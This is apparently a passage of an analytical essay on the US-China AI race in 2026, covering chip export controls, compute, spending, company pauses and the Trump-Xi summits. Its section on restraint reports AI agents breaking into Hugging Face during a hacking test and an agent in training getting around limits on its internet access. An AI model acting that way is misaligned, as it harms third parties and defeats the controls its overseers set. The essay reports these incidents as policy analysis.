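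China's electricity supply partly makes up for its weaker chips. Huawei links large numbers of these chips into systems that perform well but use more power than comparable American ones. American data centres are forecast to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 49 gigawatts. The generating capacity China adds in one year would supply more than twice as much, about 108 gigawatts, even if it produced only a fifth of its maximum output.

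The capital gap is also large. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware later put the four American companies' planned spending for 2026 at about $725 billion. China also has a new $138 billion national guidance fund, which invests state money in start-ups. The whole fund is about a fifth of that planned spending, and AI is only one of the fund's targets.

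Which country has more influence depends on the measure. Chinese models lead in downloads and in the number of models that developers build on them, and Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity. But a download may come from someone who tries a model once, and American companies earn far more from their models. American policy may leave room for Chinese cloud companies, which are expanding in emerging markets. In November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforced that, countries that wanted a local data centre would have more reason to turn to China.

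Estimates of China's lag range from a few months to two years. In April, Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. In September, Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and said some people put it at two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was explaining why he would not share American technology, so he had a reason to choose a high figure.

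Part of the disagreement may be about which models to compare. If an American company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese company matches it four months after the release, the lag is four months measured from the release and ten measured from when the American company began using the model. Gan's estimate of how long a pause could last is very sensitive to such differences.

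### Five assumptions

The table compares five common assumptions with the record up to early December 2026.

| Assumption | Where it matters | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments want the same prize | Katzke and Futerman, Roussel and colleagues, Tan | Doubtful for now |
| Each side reacts to the other | Fudenberg and Koh | Clear for chips, weak for the pace of AI research |
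| Each country acts as one player | Abraham and colleagues, Gan's agreement model | False for the United States |
| Chip controls slow the follower | Anthropic's scenarios, the Institute for Progress | Probably true in the short run |
| Nobody holds back without an enforceable agreement | The one-shot prisoner's dilemma | False for companies, untested for governments |

### Is China racing for the same prize?

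Chan points to Beijing's programmes and spending as evidence that it wants something other than AGI. The government's 2017 AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and public services. Robots are a priority in the latest five-year plan, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

Chinese laboratories also work hard to make models cheaper to run. Many of their models use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text, so a very large model needs less computation to answer. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have developed ways to process long documents with less memory.

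But a country that wanted to race and couldn't get enough chips would also work on efficiency. Chan attributes China's approach partly to shortages of compute and capital and partly to Beijing's priorities. China's behavior during these shortages is therefore weak evidence of what it would do without them.

China's response to the chips it is allowed to buy is more informative. On 20 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could get under American licences (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that expected superintelligence within two years would presumably want every H200 it could get. Low orders fit better with a government that puts independence from American suppliers first. They could also mean that Chinese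 companies were smuggling or renting better chips. Bessent was also defending his own government's policy.

There is also evidence that China is moving towards the same goal. Chan notes that Chinese laboratories are trying to improve AI at coding and at long autonomous tasks, skills it would need to automate AI research. He also compares China's drive for its own chip industry to the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes only that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

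Even if the two governments had different goals, one that preferred racing could draw the other into a race. In the RAND model, suppose that being first is worth 10 to America and 6 to China, being second is worth 4 to both, and the shared cost of accelerating is 1. As before, a country that stays slow while its rival accelerates has a 20 percent chance of being first. Accelerating alone would gain China only 0.6, less than the shared cost, so it would hold back if America did. But America would gain 1.8, more than the cost, so it would accelerate. China would then bear the cost whatever it did, so it would accelerate too.

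### Who benefits from the race story?

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and Trump has since written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* collects these examples and cites a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, which refers to technology actors as "power brokers" in the race in its title.

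Companies have an incentive to argue that any delay helps China. If officials believe this, companies can use it to oppose regulation and to ask for faster data centre permits. Trump has also made this argument against regulation, claiming that it would hold back American innovation and help China lead.

The claim that China is racing can also become self-fulfilling. In a trust dilemma, the United States should race if it thinks China is unlikely to hold back. A company that persuades US officials that China is racing therefore makes racing look like the better choice, even if nothing in China has changed. If Chinese leaders then see the United States speed up, they have a reason to do the same.

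But commercial interests differ. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, favoured selling chips to China, which would have brought his company more customers. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, questioned the motives of companies that want to slow down. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. If motives were enough to dismiss a claim, one could dismiss both the case for racing and the case for slowing down.

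The better reply to critics of the race story is that the stakes are real no matter who describes them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is what the Trump administration calls AI.) Bessent says that attackers are using Chinese models in cyberattacks.

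These are good reasons to want strong defences and capable military AI, but they do not show that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage over the other. Coming second looks intolerable because of that claim. Everything Liao and Bessent say could be true, and countermeasures could still protect a nuclear deterrent, as Fearon argues.

### Do the two countries react to each other?

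The clearest reactions concern chips. Chan describes how American controls pushed China to try much harder to make its own. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls.

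American pressure explains only part of China's effort to build its chip industry. China founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and 2000 and set out its ambition to lead the industry in 2014. In Richardson's terms, China had its own reasons to build and was also reacting to its rival.

The pattern continued in November 2026, when China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after Washington announced new chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The ministry's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

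There is much less evidence that American companies set the pace of their research in response to China. The four largest spenders planned an average of about $163 billion each for 2026, nine times Alibaba's yearly average. Competition with one another is a simpler explanation for why they spend so much more than their Chinese rivals, though they might be spending to protect a lead over China. Gan's model of three companies in one country may therefore describe this part of the contest better than a model of two governments.

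The American government doesn't act as one player either. The Commerce Department said its new chip rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of a split within the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. On 3 November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes an analyst who thinks this makes Trump less able to keep his promises to Xi.

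China has reason to take advantage of these divisions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Xi's officials need to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. A model that assigns the United States a single payoff cannot represent that strategy, or an agreement that fails because one department never wanted it.

### Do chip controls slow the follower?

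Chan thinks the controls have slowed China's AI development in the near term by making large amounts of compute harder to get. Yet Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind. He attributes this to more efficient models, as well as the smuggling, rented compute and distillation that Anthropic names.

Distillation is probably not the main explanation for China's progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all documented large campaigns to collect their models' answers, often through networks of accounts that hide who is behind them. But Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers as genuine. If he is right, stopping distillation would slow China by less than Gan's model predicts, because in that model most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion.

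Renting advanced chips in other countries used to be an easier way for Chinese companies to get around the controls. American rules restricted the sale of these chips to Chinese companies, but the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was not in itself an export.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this route. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies worldwide and can cover chips that a foreign data centre already has if it starts using them for Chinese customers. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. Morrison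 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments.

The limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre, so a company could not rent enough in one place to train a frontier model. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work. A company that rented 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected centres might therefore stay below the limit and have 14,000 chips for serving customers, though these would be poorly suited to one large training run.

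The rule's effect will depend on enforcement and perhaps on the courts. Data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which may be difficult when a Chinese company rents through an intermediary. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

The Institute for Progress estimated that unlimited H200 sales could nearly erase the American advantage in new compute. If Bessent is right that H200 orders are low, China has bought far fewer chips than that estimate assumes, and licensed sales have so far added little to its compute. The supply could grow, because Trump suggested in November that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

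Trump also defended selling older chips by arguing that China would otherwise make its own. The low orders are evidence against this, since China is building its own industry even though it could buy more H200s.

Market share is an unreliable measure of how fast China's AI chip industry is growing, because it can rise without any increase in production. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 percent before 2023. But if Nvidia had sold 90 chips and Chinese companies 10, a drop in Nvidia's sales to 14 would raise the Chinese share to 42 percent even if Chinese companies still sold only 10.

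Production plans are better evidence. According to reports that Chan cites, Chinese manufacturers aim to increase their output of advanced silicon wafers, the discs from which they cut chips, from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one to two years. They cannot import the most advanced chipmaking machines, so they have to use older ones that waste more of each wafer and raise the cost of each chip. If they reach the target anyway, that would support Liu and Lee's argument that controls boost Chinese self-reliance.

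### Does anyone show restraint?

Several companies paused some of their AI work in 2026 without an enforceable agreement. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra*. In late September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model planned for October. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

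Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, published essays on 30 November, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Both said they had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help.

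In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have slowed down. But the companies may have paused without much concern for shared danger. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits and angry customers, so it has a private reason to stop and fix the problem, like the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. The known pauses also set the companies back little. If a follower six months behind kept up its usual pace, a two-week pause would shrink the leader's lead by about a twelfth.

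In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the public-information case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the stronger team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The policy would give the least protection in a close race, and the voluntary White House Accord does not change that.

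Chinese advisers have rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum, "Development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, The Free Press Journal reported. This leaves some common ground with Amodei, since a system that rewrites its own goals is one of the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

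The refusal does not show that China would never slow down. The follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium also races until it draws level, so China would refuse now whether it planned to slow down after catching up or to race forever. Gao and Gong are advisers and academics, so they do not necessarily speak for Xi.

### From the September summit to Shenzhen

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Neither statement commits anyone to slow down, and Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

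The incident channel addresses a danger that most of the models omit. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. This question would matter especially under MAIM, where a government could mistake an accident for the start of the threatened sabotage and retaliate.

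A channel is of little use until the two sides agree on what to report. A Chinese commentary from October, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), proposed that they first define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government doesn't report one. Each government would have to admit its failures to a rival, which could use the information for propaganda or to find weaknesses.

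Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi calling for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and also reports China's opposition to the rule. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ notes that this was a new position for him, and that he gave no details of what they would be or when they would apply.

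Bessent described a more specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an inspector who watched an officer approve an attack couldn't tell whether the officer had made the decision or accepted a machine's recommendation. Liao warns that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war.

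Even if both countries kept this promise, it would not slow the development of more capable AI. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". The promise is closer to a safety rule for using AI than to the restraint in the models, though it could prevent an accidental war.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue begins"). In early December, The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

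Before the Shenzhen meeting, Chan told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought Trump was willing to talk because Trump was confident that the United States was ahead. In September, Trump had cited that lead as his reason for not opening up American AI to China.
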